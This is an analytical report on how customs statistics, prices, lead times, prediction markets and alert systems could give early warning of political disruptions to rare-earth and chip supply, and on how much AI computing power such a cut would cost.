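| 66 | 9 June | Headline figures: all rare-earth exports rose 23% in May |
| 77 | 20 June | Detailed figures: magnet exports in May were down 74% on the year |

The detailed figures gave six days' warning of Suzuki's stoppage, which Autocar Professional dates from 26 May to 6 June. The headline figures were misleading. The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025) explains that they cover every kind of rare earth, including many that needed no licence. They could have suggested that exports were booming in May, when magnet shipments fell to their lowest since February 2020. By the time the magnet figures for May came out, Suzuki was returning to full production.

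China's magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, less than half of April's already reduced amount, GDN Online reported. Shipments to the United States fell more steeply, from about 620 tonnes a month in the first quarter to 246 in April and 46 in May, according to the metals data company SMM (2025). They recovered to 619 tonnes in July, after the trade truce, Bloomberg Government reported in *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025).

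Some of the fall came from confusion at the ports. All rare-earth magnets share one customs code, so officials unsure about the rule held up weaker magnets that didn't need a licence. The shared code also means that the published figures combine controlled magnets with the rest.

Factory stoppages are an imperfect measure too. Ford Authority (2025) reports that Ford had already planned to close its Chicago plant for a week later in the year, and moved the closure forward to May when a supplier ran out of magnets. Ford therefore lost less production than the closure suggests. But the shortage was real. In June, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told Bloomberg TV that magnet supply was "hand-to-mouth" (Fortune, 2025).

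The seven weeks between the rule and Suzuki's stoppage mostly reflect how many parts carmakers and their suppliers had in stock. A chip factory with a 90-day stock of a material would still have had about six weeks' supply when the first detailed customs figures came out, so customs data can come early enough for chipmakers to act on.

The delay would be longer early in the year because China usually releases its January and February trade figures together in March. If China lets its suspended rare-earth rules take effect on 10 January 2027, the first country-by-country figures would probably appear around 20 March, ten weeks later.

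### Comparing destinations, and weight with value

China's pressure on Japan in 2026 barely showed in China's total magnet exports. In July, magnet exports to Japan were 52.2% lower than a year earlier, while exports to the whole world were only 3.6% lower, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. A worldwide fall in demand could not easily explain that difference. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reported record sales for the first half of the year, even though China was limiting supplies to the United States and Japan.

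One month's figures can mislead. Magnet shipments to Japan nearly doubled in August, from 111 tonnes to 212, but were still 17.1% below the previous year's level, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). Unwrought tungsten was still down 94.7%. By July, exports of tungsten carbide, used in cutting tools, had been zero for six months. The tungsten figures are much stronger evidence of a political cut than the magnet figures because they are close to zero and have stayed there.

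The latest fall in China's rare-earth magnet exports to the United States is ambiguous. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that they dropped 20% between July and August 2026, to 512 tonnes, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington. China may have been reminding the Americans of its leverage, but a few large buyers changing their delivery dates could also produce a fall of that size. August exports were still more than ten times those of May 2025.

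Dollar figures can hide a fall in export tonnage. The value of China's rare-earth exports rose 45% in the year to October 2026, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Their weight fell 8.7% over the first ten months, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). The figures cover different periods, so they don't strictly conflict, but higher prices could easily have offset a smaller volume. China's chip exports rose 137.1% by value in October. Factories can't expand that fast, so much of the increase probably came from higher memory prices.

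### Deliveries, from the earliest signal to the latest

Several countries publish trade statistics on finished chips and memory, some much sooner than China does. The following table shows roughly when each measure would first reflect a Chinese restriction on flights out of Taiwan that began on 3 March.

| Measure | Who publishes it | First evidence | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight cancellations | Airlines, airports and flight-tracking sites | 3 March | Typhoons, strikes, military exercises |
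| Air cargo rates | Indices such as the weekly TAC Index | Within about a week | Fuel costs, holiday shopping |
| South Korean exports, first 10 days | Korea Customs Service | 11 March | Public holidays, memory prices |
| South Korean exports, first 20 days | Korea Customs Service | 21 March | Public holidays, memory prices |
| Taiwan's monthly exports | Ministry of Finance | About 8 April | Server prices, stockpiling before tariffs |
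| TSMC's monthly revenue | TSMC | 10 April | Shipment dates, exchange rates |
| Nvidia's quarterly results | Nvidia | Late May | New products, customers' schedules |

Flight cancellations are the fastest signal, but they produce false alarms. Korean Air and Asiana cancelled flights to Taipei during China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, then resumed them within days. Passenger planes also carry chips, so cancelling their flights reduces the space for shipments. The most important questions are whether cargo airlines stop as well and whether the cancellations last longer than an announced exercise.

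Air cargo rates are more informative when compared between airports. If fuel becomes more expensive, rates from Taipei, Seoul and Hong Kong should rise together. If only Taipei's rates jump, airlines are probably short of space there. Chips are so valuable that the rate itself hardly matters. If flights stop completely, there may be no rate to compare.

South Korea's customs service publishes trade figures unusually early, before the month is over. They include separate totals for chip exports and for all exports to Taiwan, where much South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes for packaging. A sudden fall in exports to Taiwan but not to other countries would be an early sign that memory was no longer reaching the packaging lines.

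Holidays badly distort figures for short periods. In the first ten days of October 2025, South Korea's exports per working day were a third higher than a year before, but its total exports were 15.2% lower because the autumn holiday left 3.5 working days, compared with 5.5 the previous year.

Taiwan's export figures separate chips from servers and give the main destinations. They record the first country that goods enter, so accelerators sent to Mexico for assembly count as exports to Mexico even if an American company will use them. Like South Korea's figures, they measure value, so a more expensive generation of servers can raise the total even if fewer machines are shipped.

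TSMC, like other companies listed in Taiwan, has to publish its monthly revenue by the 10th of the following month. Its revenue fell 17.7% from May to June 2025 and rose 22.5% in July, although nothing had interrupted production. The Taiwan dollar had just risen sharply, which reduced the reported value of TSMC's mostly US-dollar revenue, and large shipments are not spread evenly from month to month. If TSMC shipped nothing for five days, it would lose about a sixth of a month's revenue, roughly the same as the fall in June 2025.

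If TSMC started fewer wafers, the drop would appear in revenue even later, after the company had sold the wafers already in production. The monthly figures can confirm that a past shock, such as the loss of Qatari helium, did little damage, but they can't rule out damage that hasn't yet affected sales.

### Quoted lead times

Makers of accelerators, memory and chipmaking tools tell customers how long they will have to wait, but no official series collects these lead times. They appear irregularly in company filings, brokers' reports and the press. Nvidia warned in its accounts of waits of more than 12 months, and ASML's most advanced machines usually take more than a year to arrive. In 2026 ASML stopped reporting new orders every quarter, and it now publishes its backlog once a year, so outsiders have less warning of a change in demand.

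A lead time is roughly the number of unfilled orders divided by monthly output. With 1.2 million accelerators on order and an output of 100,000 a month, a new customer waits 12 months. If a shortage of materials cuts output by a quarter, the wait grows to 16 months. It also grows to 16 months if output stays the same and unfilled orders increase by a third, so a customer can't tell from the quoted lead time alone which of the two has happened.

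Shipments fall by a quarter in the first case and stay level in the second, so a longer lead time means little without delivery figures. Fear of a shortage can also lengthen lead times by itself, because customers order early, or order the same chips from two suppliers and plan to cancel one of the orders.

Lead times for chipmaking tools give the earliest warning of supply problems. A machine that arrives six months late delays the factory that was going to use it but doesn't reduce current chip output. A shortage of spare parts is more urgent because it can stop machines that are already running.

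### What accelerators and memory cost

Large buyers agree memory prices with manufacturers for a month or a quarter at a time. TrendForce surveys both sides and publishes average contract prices, usually at the end of the month. It also tracks daily spot prices for small lots. Spot prices move first, but few chips are sold that way, and traders may be guessing. The price of HBM matters most to AI developers but is the hardest to follow, because manufacturers usually negotiate long contracts in private.

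Accelerator rents are easier to track because cloud companies advertise hourly prices, which firms such as Silicon Data turn into daily indices. Rents can rise before deliveries fall, because developers who expect fewer new chips will compete for those already installed. But rents can also rise for many ordinary reasons. In January 2026, Amazon raised the price of reserving a server with eight Nvidia H200s by 15%, from $34.61 an hour to $39.80, citing the supply and demand it expected that quarter.

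Rents for an older chip normally fall as newer chips arrive. H100 rents fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025. The first effect of an interruption might therefore be that rents stop falling, which is easy to overlook.

A difference in resale prices between countries can show that a restriction is working. In mid-2025, the Financial Times found smuggled servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each selling in China for about 50% more than similar servers in the United States. The gap reflects the risk and expense of getting round American export rules. Demand alone wouldn't explain the gap, since demand for AI chips was high in both countries.

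Rental prices, however, can be low even when exports are restricted. In September 2024, the same newspaper found that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, even though the United States had restricted exports of the chip for two years. China evidently had enough A100s, including smuggled ones, for companies to compete on price. A low rent for an old chip is weak evidence that developers can get new ones.

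### Why the 2026 memory shortage was easy to misread

Memory prices were rising fast before the Gulf war cut off Qatari helium. In early January 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55% to 60% that quarter. A month later, still before the war, it raised the forecast to between 90% and 95%. Someone who first looked at memory prices in April could easily have blamed the severe shortage on the loss of helium.

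The main cause was demand from AI data centres. The research firm IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took about half of the available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026 (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). HBM made this worse because, according to Micron, it takes roughly three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same number of gigabytes. When manufacturers switched production to HBM, they had much less memory left to sell to makers of phones and computers.

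How much the shortage affected buyers depended on what they could pay and whether they had contracts. IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%. It expected sales of phones costing less than $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. The shortage affected cheap phones most because memory makes up a large share of their cost. Data centre owners could pay far more for the same chips.

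Delays and high prices would look similar in a political cut. The difference is in who gets fewer goods, and from where.

| Evidence | More likely a political cut | More likely a demand surge |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity shipped | Falls sharply to the target | Level or rising overall |
| Origin | One country's exporters deliver late | Suppliers everywhere deliver late |
| Route | Rates jump from one airport or port | Rates rise on many routes |
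| Buyers who lose out | Those of one nationality, or on a list | Those who pay least or have no contract |
| Prices | A gap opens between countries | Rise in most countries |
| Timing | Sudden, soon after a rule or dispute | Builds over several quarters |

None of these signs is enough by itself. South Korea makes most of the world's memory, so a demand surge also produces long waits for South Korean goods. Comparing South Korean suppliers with others that make the same product can help distinguish a demand surge from an export disruption. In 2026, Micron's prices rose along with those of Samsung and SK Hynix. That wouldn't have happened if only South Korean exports had been disrupted and buyers could have switched to Micron at the old price. But a large enough cut in South Korean exports would eventually raise Micron's prices too, so this comparison works best in the first few weeks.

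Because Chinese phone makers sell many cheap phones, a shortage that hit makers of cheap phones hardest could look like discrimination against China. Comparing Chinese makers with makers of equally cheap phones elsewhere would test this. If both had shortages, the phones' low price is the better explanation.

Political pressure and strong demand can also raise a price at the same time. The price of tungsten hexafluoride gas tripled in the year to June 2026, while memory makers were expanding and China was withholding tungsten powder from Japanese gas makers. The price alone couldn't show how much each contributed. But China's exports of high-purity powder to Japan had stopped, whereas higher demand would have increased them.

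A rule that treats all buyers alike is harder to recognise from the pattern of trade. China's magnet rule applied to every country, so the best evidence that weak demand didn't cause the steep fall in export tonnage was that car factories were trying to buy more magnets than they could get.

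## How can the signals be combined without too many false alarms?

Political interruptions to chip supply are rare, so most alarms from even a good indicator will be false. Waiting for a second indicator to show the same warning removes most of the false alarms, provided the two don't react to the same news. Insurance premiums, freight rates and share prices often do, so a jump in all three may be little better evidence than a jump in one.

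Nobody has shown that any indicator can reliably predict this kind of interruption. Researchers have tested prediction markets, news-reading models and trade-data alerts on related events, with modest results.

### Why most alarms are false

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a political disruption of chip supply begins in 0.5% of months, or about once every 17 years. An indicator sounds an alarm in 60% of the months before a disruption and in 5% of other months. Over 10,000 months, the alarms would look like this:

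| | Months before a disruption | Other months | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 50 | 9,950 | |
| One indicator sounds | 30 | about 498 | about 6% |
| Two independent indicators both sound | 18 | about 25 | about 42% |

Waiting for both signals makes an alarm far more credible, but they occur together before only 18 of the 50 disruptions, so the other 32 would be missed.

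The same calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm is 12 times as common before a disruption as at other times (60% divided by 5%), so each alarm multiplies the odds of a disruption by 12. The odds start at 1 to 199, rise to 12 to 199 after one alarm, and reach 144 to 199 after two. A quiet indicator lowers the odds, so if one of the two sounds and the other stays quiet, the probability is only about 2.5%.

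But if an indicator seldom rises before a crisis, a steady reading is weak evidence that no crisis is coming. War-risk premiums didn't rise just before the 2026 Gulf war, so steady premiums for Taiwan offer little reassurance.

How sure a company needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If the chance of a loss is 6%, a precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking when the loss is more than about 18 times the precaution's cost. If the chance is 42%, the loss only needs to be more than about 2.4 times the cost. An AI developer might ask its suppliers about their stocks after one alarm, but wait for two before paying to bring forward a large order.

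The result also depends heavily on how likely a disruption was before any alarm, and published forecasts for Taiwan differ several-fold. The table spreads each forecast's probability evenly over the period it covers, then applies the illustrative alarms.

| Forecast | Chance per month | After one alarm | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, blockade or attack: 1% in six months | 0.17% | 2% | 19% |
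| Customs quarantine: 29% before 2030 | 0.6% | 6% | 45% |
| Full quarantine: 20% in 2027–28 | 0.9% | 10% | 57% |

The lowest figure is a consensus from late 2025 in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and covers only military action. The middle figure comes from will_aldred's *Will China impose a customs quarantine on Taiwan before the following years?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, which only 11 people had answered by November 2024. The highest is from Continuum Economics' *Taiwan*, which defines a full quarantine as including inspections, boardings, searches and seizures.

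Continuum Economics had put the risk at 10–15%, but raised it because of the coast guard's patrols and radio questions this summer. If those were its only reason, the increase implies that it considered them roughly 1.4 to 2.3 times as likely before a quarantine as otherwise. By that estimate, they are much weaker evidence than the illustrative alarm, which has a ratio of 12.

### Why insurance, freight and share prices move together

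Multiplying the odds twice works only if a false alarm in one indicator doesn't make a false alarm in the other more likely. Suppose China announces a military exercise near Taiwan. Within a day or two, underwriters may quote higher premiums, airlines may cancel flights, pushing up air cargo rates, and investors may sell TSMC's shares. All three alarms would be reactions to the same announcement.

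These prices also affect each other directly. A shipping company that pays more for war-risk insurance will try to recover the extra cost by raising its freight rates, and investors may then lower their valuations of companies that depend on the route.

Even moderate overlap between indicators removes most of the benefit of adding a second one. Suppose that when premiums give a false alarm, share prices also give one 50% of the time instead of 5%. Suppose also that when premiums correctly warn of a disruption, share prices do too 80% of the time. The probability of a disruption when both give a warning is then about 9% instead of 42%.

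Adding an index of political tension may not help either. The best-known one, described in Caldara and Iacoviello's *Overview and Paper*, counts newspaper articles about geopolitical tensions. Share prices and investment tend to fall after the index rises, so an analyst who uses both the index and share prices may count the same tension twice.

A combination of indicators is more reliable when their false alarms have different causes. A typhoon can ground flights from Taipei without stopping China's tungsten shipments to Japan, and a rush of AI orders can lengthen delivery times without bringing coast guard ships to Kaohsiung. Ship positions, legal notices and tonnages shipped to one country should therefore share fewer false alarms than three market prices would. But they can still share a political cause, since a quarrel between Beijing and Tokyo could lead to both patrols and export restrictions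 without a quarantine of Taiwan following.

### What have official alert systems caught?

The European Commission has a method, SCAN (Supply Chain Alert Notification), for finding imports whose price is rising while their quantity falls. A surge in demand would normally raise both, so a falling quantity at a rising price suggests a supply problem. The method also checks whether the EU depends on a few foreign suppliers that it couldn't easily replace.

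*Applying the SCAN methodology to the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Bonnet and Ciani, 2023) covers 74 products, from raw materials to finished chips. Ten were at medium or high risk, and six of those showed distress between November 2022 and January 2023. One was an old type of memory chip holding at most 512 megabits. Buyers switching to newer memory could also reduce imports and raise the average price, so that alert may not have reflected a supply problem.

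Bonnet and Ciani also tried the method on a past shortage, which few others seem to have done for chips. In December 2020, a power failure hit a memory factory in Taiwan, and a drought strained the island's factories the following year. EU imports of Taiwanese memory began to rise in price and fall in quantity in early 2021, but the large changes came only in the second half of the year, at least six months after the power failure. Bonnet and Ciani suggest that existing contracts and stocks caused the delay. This was one case with several overlapping causes, including pandemic demand, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

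Other governments rely on companies to report trouble. The U.S. Department of Commerce collects reports of shutdowns and other disruptions through its *Semiconductor Alert Mechanism* and asks for reports of potential disruptions anywhere in the world. The EU launched a similar pilot, according to SupplyChainBrain's *EU Introduces Alert System for Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Jennings reports in *US-led semiconductor alliance setting up ‘early warning system’ to protect supply chains* that the United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have planned to warn one another too.

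Company reports can come sooner than customs data, but a company may not want to tell a government or its customers that it is running short. There seems to be no public count of how many alerts these systems have issued and how many proved right. *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* (2022), from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, questions the whole approach and argues that governments should push industry to do the monitoring. Insurers also want better information. *Geopolitics and war risk insurance* (Lau, 2026) calls for the shipping industry to share safety data for early warnings, but offers no results from such a system.

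### Forecasts from news and company reports

The clearest accuracy figures come from a language model that reads the news. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained it to estimate the chance that a monthly index of trade disruption would rise by an unusually large amount the following month, for each of 25 countries and 88 products.

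The trained model was tested on 452 forecasts made between October 2025 and January 2026. Large rises followed 10.4% of them, or about 47. Of the 46 forecasts that the model rated most likely, about a tenth of the total, a large rise followed 16 (35%). These alarms therefore caught roughly a third of the large rises. OpenAI's GPT-5, without the special training, was right on only 9% of its top tenth, and its probabilities were less accurate than giving the historical average every time. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so a newer model might do better.

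The trained model's alarms were right 35% of the time, compared with 6% in the illustrative example, because the events it was predicting were more common. If it kept the same rates of hits and false alarms for an event that begins in 0.5% of months, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. The index also rises for reasons other than political pressure, such as strikes and storms.

Research on the chip industry itself is further from predicting political pressure. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) uses a network of 15,186 companies to forecast how supply stress will affect the accounts of 116 chip firms one or two quarters ahead. Such a forecast could give a firm time to prepare, but an ordinary slowdown can cause supply stress as easily as a government can.

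A risk matrix ranks possible problems by how much damage they would do and, in some versions, how urgent they are. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes one built with a language model, which extracted 76,207 risks and opportunities from the public reports of Intel, Infineon and three other companies. A different language model checked 500 of them and rated 76% fully valid and 92.6% at least partly valid.

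The matrix's ranking of risks agreed only moderately with that of a human expert. The correlation averaged 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement) and ranged from 0.24 for the wafer maker Siltronic to 0.97 for Infineon. Trade restrictions were among the top risks for all five companies. The matrix is useful for deciding what to watch, but it can't show when trouble is near because companies list such risks in calm years too. Salkić and colleagues didn't measure how many risks the matrix missed.

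Newspaper indices of geopolitical tension change from day to day. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) used a language model to score about five million articles published between 1960 and 2025, which produced fewer false positives than searching for keywords. But newspapers mostly report tension after something has happened. For example, a China–Taiwan index in BBVA Research's *Big Data Geopolitics Monitor* (2025) rose after China launched its exercises in December 2025. None of these indices appears to have a published test against interruptions to chip supply.

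### How well do prediction markets work?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a deadline, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, checked how early prices on Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, moved before 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. The main contract was priced at 50 cents or more for 56% of events one day before the first news report, and for 43% a week before. For scheduled central-bank decisions, the figures were 100% and 98%.

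The day before the event, the median price was 32 cents for military strikes but 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures. The second group is the closest thing to a test of forecasting trade coercion, but it includes only 18 events, all prominent enough for somebody to have opened a market on them. A new licence rule for an obscure metal might have no market.

Prices were also much better at showing whether an event would happen than when. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, while one with a December deadline cost 75. Traders thought a strike was likely by December, but not that week. A reader could easily have expected a strike sooner after seeing only the December price, or dismissed the danger after seeing only the February one.

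Combining contracts with different deadlines slightly reduces false alarms. Fan and colleagues used this method to warn of events within the next seven days. When they set the threshold to catch half of the events, 26.5% of the warnings were correct, compared with 21.1% of warnings from a single contract.

Those results imply that the market gave a false alarm on just under 6% of the days when no event followed, which makes it about as good as the illustrative indicator. A quarter of its warnings were right because the events were fairly common, following 3.9% of the daily readings. If they had followed only 0.5% of the readings, about 4% of its warnings would have been right.

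Another problem with Polymarket's Taiwan contracts is that the blockade rules, as copied by Struct, exclude customs delays and the inspection of a single ship unless it forms part of a wider pattern of denying access. China could search one or two ships, as in the limited quarantine in the CSIS scenario, without triggering a payout, so traders would have no reason to bid up the price beforehand.

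The prediction-market price of a blockade by June 2026 reached 24% in October 2025 and was 10% that December, according to an article on Webull. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave military action of any kind about a 1% chance over nearly the same six months as the December price. No blockade followed, but that doesn't show which estimate was better, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. However, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets tend to be too close to 50%, so the true chance of an unlikely event is often lower than its price.

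### Most indicators have no track record

China has never imposed a customs quarantine on Taiwan, so nobody can test an indicator against one. War-risk insurance has a short record elsewhere, and it gave some warning in the Black Sea but none at Hormuz. There appear to be no published tests of licence processing times, chip delivery times, air cargo rates or accelerator rents against past political interruptions.

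Testing the signals against past interruptions would be of limited help because there have been so few. If a signal had triggered an alarm before six of ten past interruptions, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Analysts also tend to choose signals because they moved before a famous crisis, which makes the signals look more reliable than they are. A fair test would set the alarm threshold in advance and count every alarm, including those in quiet years.

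### Which signal would come first?

Each period in this table starts at the first clear signal and ends when factories or buyers run short. The periods are estimates based on known stocks and past cases, not measured averages.

| Type of pressure | First signal expected | Likely notice | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Coast guard ships gather off Kaohsiung, or China announces a customs rule | About 13 days from the announcement if every gas tanker stays away; longer if some arrive | Patrols or exercises that end without a customs rule |
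| Missing inputs | A supplier says it can't deliver, or tankers turn back | 11–33 days for natural gas; weeks to months for helium | Prices jump, but other suppliers can still deliver |
| Materials licences | A ministry publishes a rule, then exports to one country fall | About 7 weeks for car parts in 2025; around 13 weeks for a chipmaker with 90 days of stock | Exports fall because buyers stocked up early |
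| Chip licences | The government writes to the chipmaker or publishes a rule | None for chips not yet shipped | A backlog of applications, or a planned rule that never takes effect |

For a quarantine, the 13 days are the two days between the announcement and the rule plus the 11 days of gas that Taiwan keeps in storage. Ships gathering off Kaohsiung could add days or weeks of warning, but they would probably gather for an exercise too. The announcement is much stronger evidence, so an alert system should give a published rule far more weight than several days of unusual ship movements.

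### What if there are only 48 hours, or none?

Governments often impose export controls with almost no notice. Japan gave three days' notice before its 2019 controls on chip chemicals, and China gave none before its rare-earth rule of April 2025. A monthly index can't warn of a decision that a government announces and carries out between two updates.

A government that plans ahead might reveal its intentions through its economic preparations. CSIS's *Economic Indicators of Chinese Military Action against Taiwan*, written in 2022, lists short-term signs of an approaching conflict. China might tighten controls on money leaving the country, sell foreign assets quickly, suspend important exports, ration fuel, or stop some officials and workers from travelling abroad.

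But Beijing would have good reasons to delay these steps, which would warn other governments and could set off hoarding or panic in financial markets. Chinese leaders might tell only a few officials and leave the rest until after the operation began. Russia spent years reducing its exposure to sanctions before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and most observers took this as a defensive policy. CSIS therefore expects economic signs to be inconclusive unless they appear alongside others, such as troop movements. A quarantine would need even less preparation than a war.

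Even so, a company that misses the decision can act before the shortage. If China announced a customs rule on a Monday, tracking data could show by the end of the week whether gas tankers were still heading for Taiwan. That would leave about a week before the stored gas ran out, assuming no tanker had arrived since the rule took effect. A week is too short to negotiate new contracts, so the company would have to decide beforehand what to do if the tankers turned back.

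### How stockpiling changes the data

Companies that expect a shortage buy early, and their purchases can hide a real interruption or create the appearance of one. Suppose a factory imports and uses 100 tonnes of a chemical each month. Worried about a new export rule, it buys an extra two months' supply, so its imports jump to 300 tonnes. If the worry then passes, the factory uses up the extra stock and imports nothing for two months. Customs data would show imports tripling and then falling to zero, although the supplier had restricted nothing.

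This makes the first figures after a real restriction hard to interpret. China's gallium and germanium exports fell to zero in August 2023, but exporters had rushed out extra shipments the month before. If buyers had stocked up, the new licence rule disrupted their factories much less than the drop to zero suggests.

Missing a real disruption is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Bonnet and Ciani point out that after a factory breaks down, its customers may rush to buy whatever its suppliers have in storage. Imports then rise for a while and fall only once the stocks are gone. A system that waits for quantities to drop would give no warning while the last reserves were being shipped.

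China's purchases are just as ambiguous. China might stock up on chipmaking equipment because it plans to put pressure on Taiwan, or because it fears new American export controls. Beijing rarely publishes the size of its reserves, so outsiders often can't tell whether imports are going to factories or into storage.

Inventory figures would solve much of this problem, but companies keep them secret. In *Detecting Early Warning Signals by Tracing Supply Chain Disruptions*, Hao, Long and colleagues (2026) propose that each company compress its stock history into a summary and share only that with similar companies. If several summaries start to look alike, the companies may have a common supplier problem, which the method then traces upstream.

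In simulations, the method found broken supply links better than watching for low stocks did. It did worse when companies bought from several levels of the supply chain, as Nvidia does from memory makers, foundries and assemblers. Hao and colleagues haven't yet tried it on real companies. A scare that made companies stockpile at once would also make their inventories move together, so the method could mistake the scare for a broken link.

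A public warning can start a rush to buy. If a government warns that a gas is running short, chipmakers will order more of it, and the smaller ones may find none left even if the original threat never disrupts supply. In the system that Hao and colleagues propose, only the two companies on either side of a broken link would learn exactly where it was, while others would receive a general alert. That protects trade secrets, but a general alert could lead companies to stock up on everything.

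## How much computing power would be lost, and how soon?

Installed accelerators keep working when new ones stop arriving, so a cut in supply would leave AI services running but deprive developers of the growth in computing power they are counting on. If 90% of new accelerators failed to arrive for three months, the world's compute would end up about 19% below its expected level. If the shortfall lasted a year, compute would be about 54% below the expected level, although still slightly higher than when the shortfall began.

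These figures assume that the factories can resume work on their unfinished wafers after a stoppage. If a blackout ruined those wafers, the factories would have to start again from bare silicon, and a three-month stoppage could leave compute about 45% below trend.

### How much compute is already installed

Researchers add up different accelerators by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

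Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Data centres need time to install chips, so probably only 12 to 16 million H100e were running by then. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts global capacity at 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026, which fits a delay of about three months between sale and use.

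Sales figures give a rough estimate of how much AI computing power will be running at the end of 2026. Companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, companies would have sold another 19 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the cumulative total to 39 million. Most of those chips should be running by the end of December.

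A different calculation gives a similar answer. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and the same growth from 16 million would give about 42 million. The examples below use 40 million, with about 10 million more arriving each quarter. That rate is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. But most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two, and the total could easily be several million higher or lower.

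The nine-month doubling time applies to new sales. Total installed computing power has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that it has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow to the same rate. Li's figure of 2.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months, is already close to that rate.

Growth in sales may be slowing further. Epoch AI finds some evidence of this, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's sales by July.

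Accelerators probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI, but its totals include chips that have been retired. This makes little difference now because most of the chips are new. Total computing power tripled in 2025 and has more than doubled since, so chips from before 2025 provide only about 15% of it.

### A simple model of the loss

The missing compute at the end of a cut is:

f × S × (2^((L+D)/T) − 2^(L/T))

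- S is the compute running when the cut begins, here 40 million H100e.
- T is the time it takes the total to double, here nine months.
- L is the delay before the cut affects the number of chips that data centres switch on, here two months.
- D is the length of the cut.
- f is the share of new compute lost, here 0.9. The remaining tenth allows for Chinese chips and other production outside Taiwan.

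If supply were cut for three months, chips already on their way would keep arriving for two months, bringing the world's total to 47 million H100e. The total would normally grow to 59 million over the next three months, but the world would lose 90% of that 12 million increase, or about 11 million H100e.

| Length of cut | Compute expected at the end | Compute actually running | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
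| Two weeks | 48 million | 47 million | 3% |
| Three months | 59 million | 48 million | 19% |
| Twelve months | 118 million | 54 million | 54% |

Compute still grows by about 15% during the year-long cut, from 47 million to 54 million. Developers could therefore keep serving the users they had when the cut began, but they couldn't serve the additional users they had expected or build the larger training clusters they had planned.

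The percentage shortfall is f × (1 − 2^(−D/T)), which doesn't depend on the production delay L. A longer delay gives developers more warning, but they eventually face the same gap in deliveries. The number of missing chips even increases slightly, because the industry is larger by the time the gap arrives.

### Which assumption matters most?

The loss of computing power depends most on the length of the gap in deliveries, which can be much longer or shorter than the political restriction that caused it. The following table changes one assumption at a time in the three-month example.

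| Assumption | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Original example | 19% |
| Compute doubles every 7 months | 23% |
| Compute doubles every 12 months | 14% |
| Half of new compute is lost, not 90% | 10% |
| Buyers have two months of spare chips | 7% |
| The stoppage ruins all wafers in production | 45% |

Spare chips help because buyers can install them during the gap. Two months' worth would shorten a three-month gap to one month. Chips that are on their way don't help like this, because data centres already plan to install them.

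Some companies have chips they can't use yet. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because suitable buildings weren't ready, according to Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*. A shortage of electricity can also leave chips idle. The International Energy Agency found that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres, according to Morales (2026), *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A company that is waiting for a grid connection loses no computing power if its chips arrive a month late.

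Ruined wafers have the opposite effect. If a blackout destroyed everything in production, a factory that restarted after three months would need about six more months to deliver its first chips, so deliveries would stop for about nine months. The 45% figure is the worst case, because some wafers would probably survive.

The recovery also depends on whether companies keep building factories and filling them with machines during the cut. If they do, production can return to its expected level when the cut ends, and a year after a three-month cut, compute would be about 7% below trend. If expansion stops too, production resumes at its pre-cut level and grows from there, and compute would be about 20% below trend at the same point. A year after a twelve-month cut, compute would be about 22% below trend if expansion had continued and about 58% below if it had stopped.

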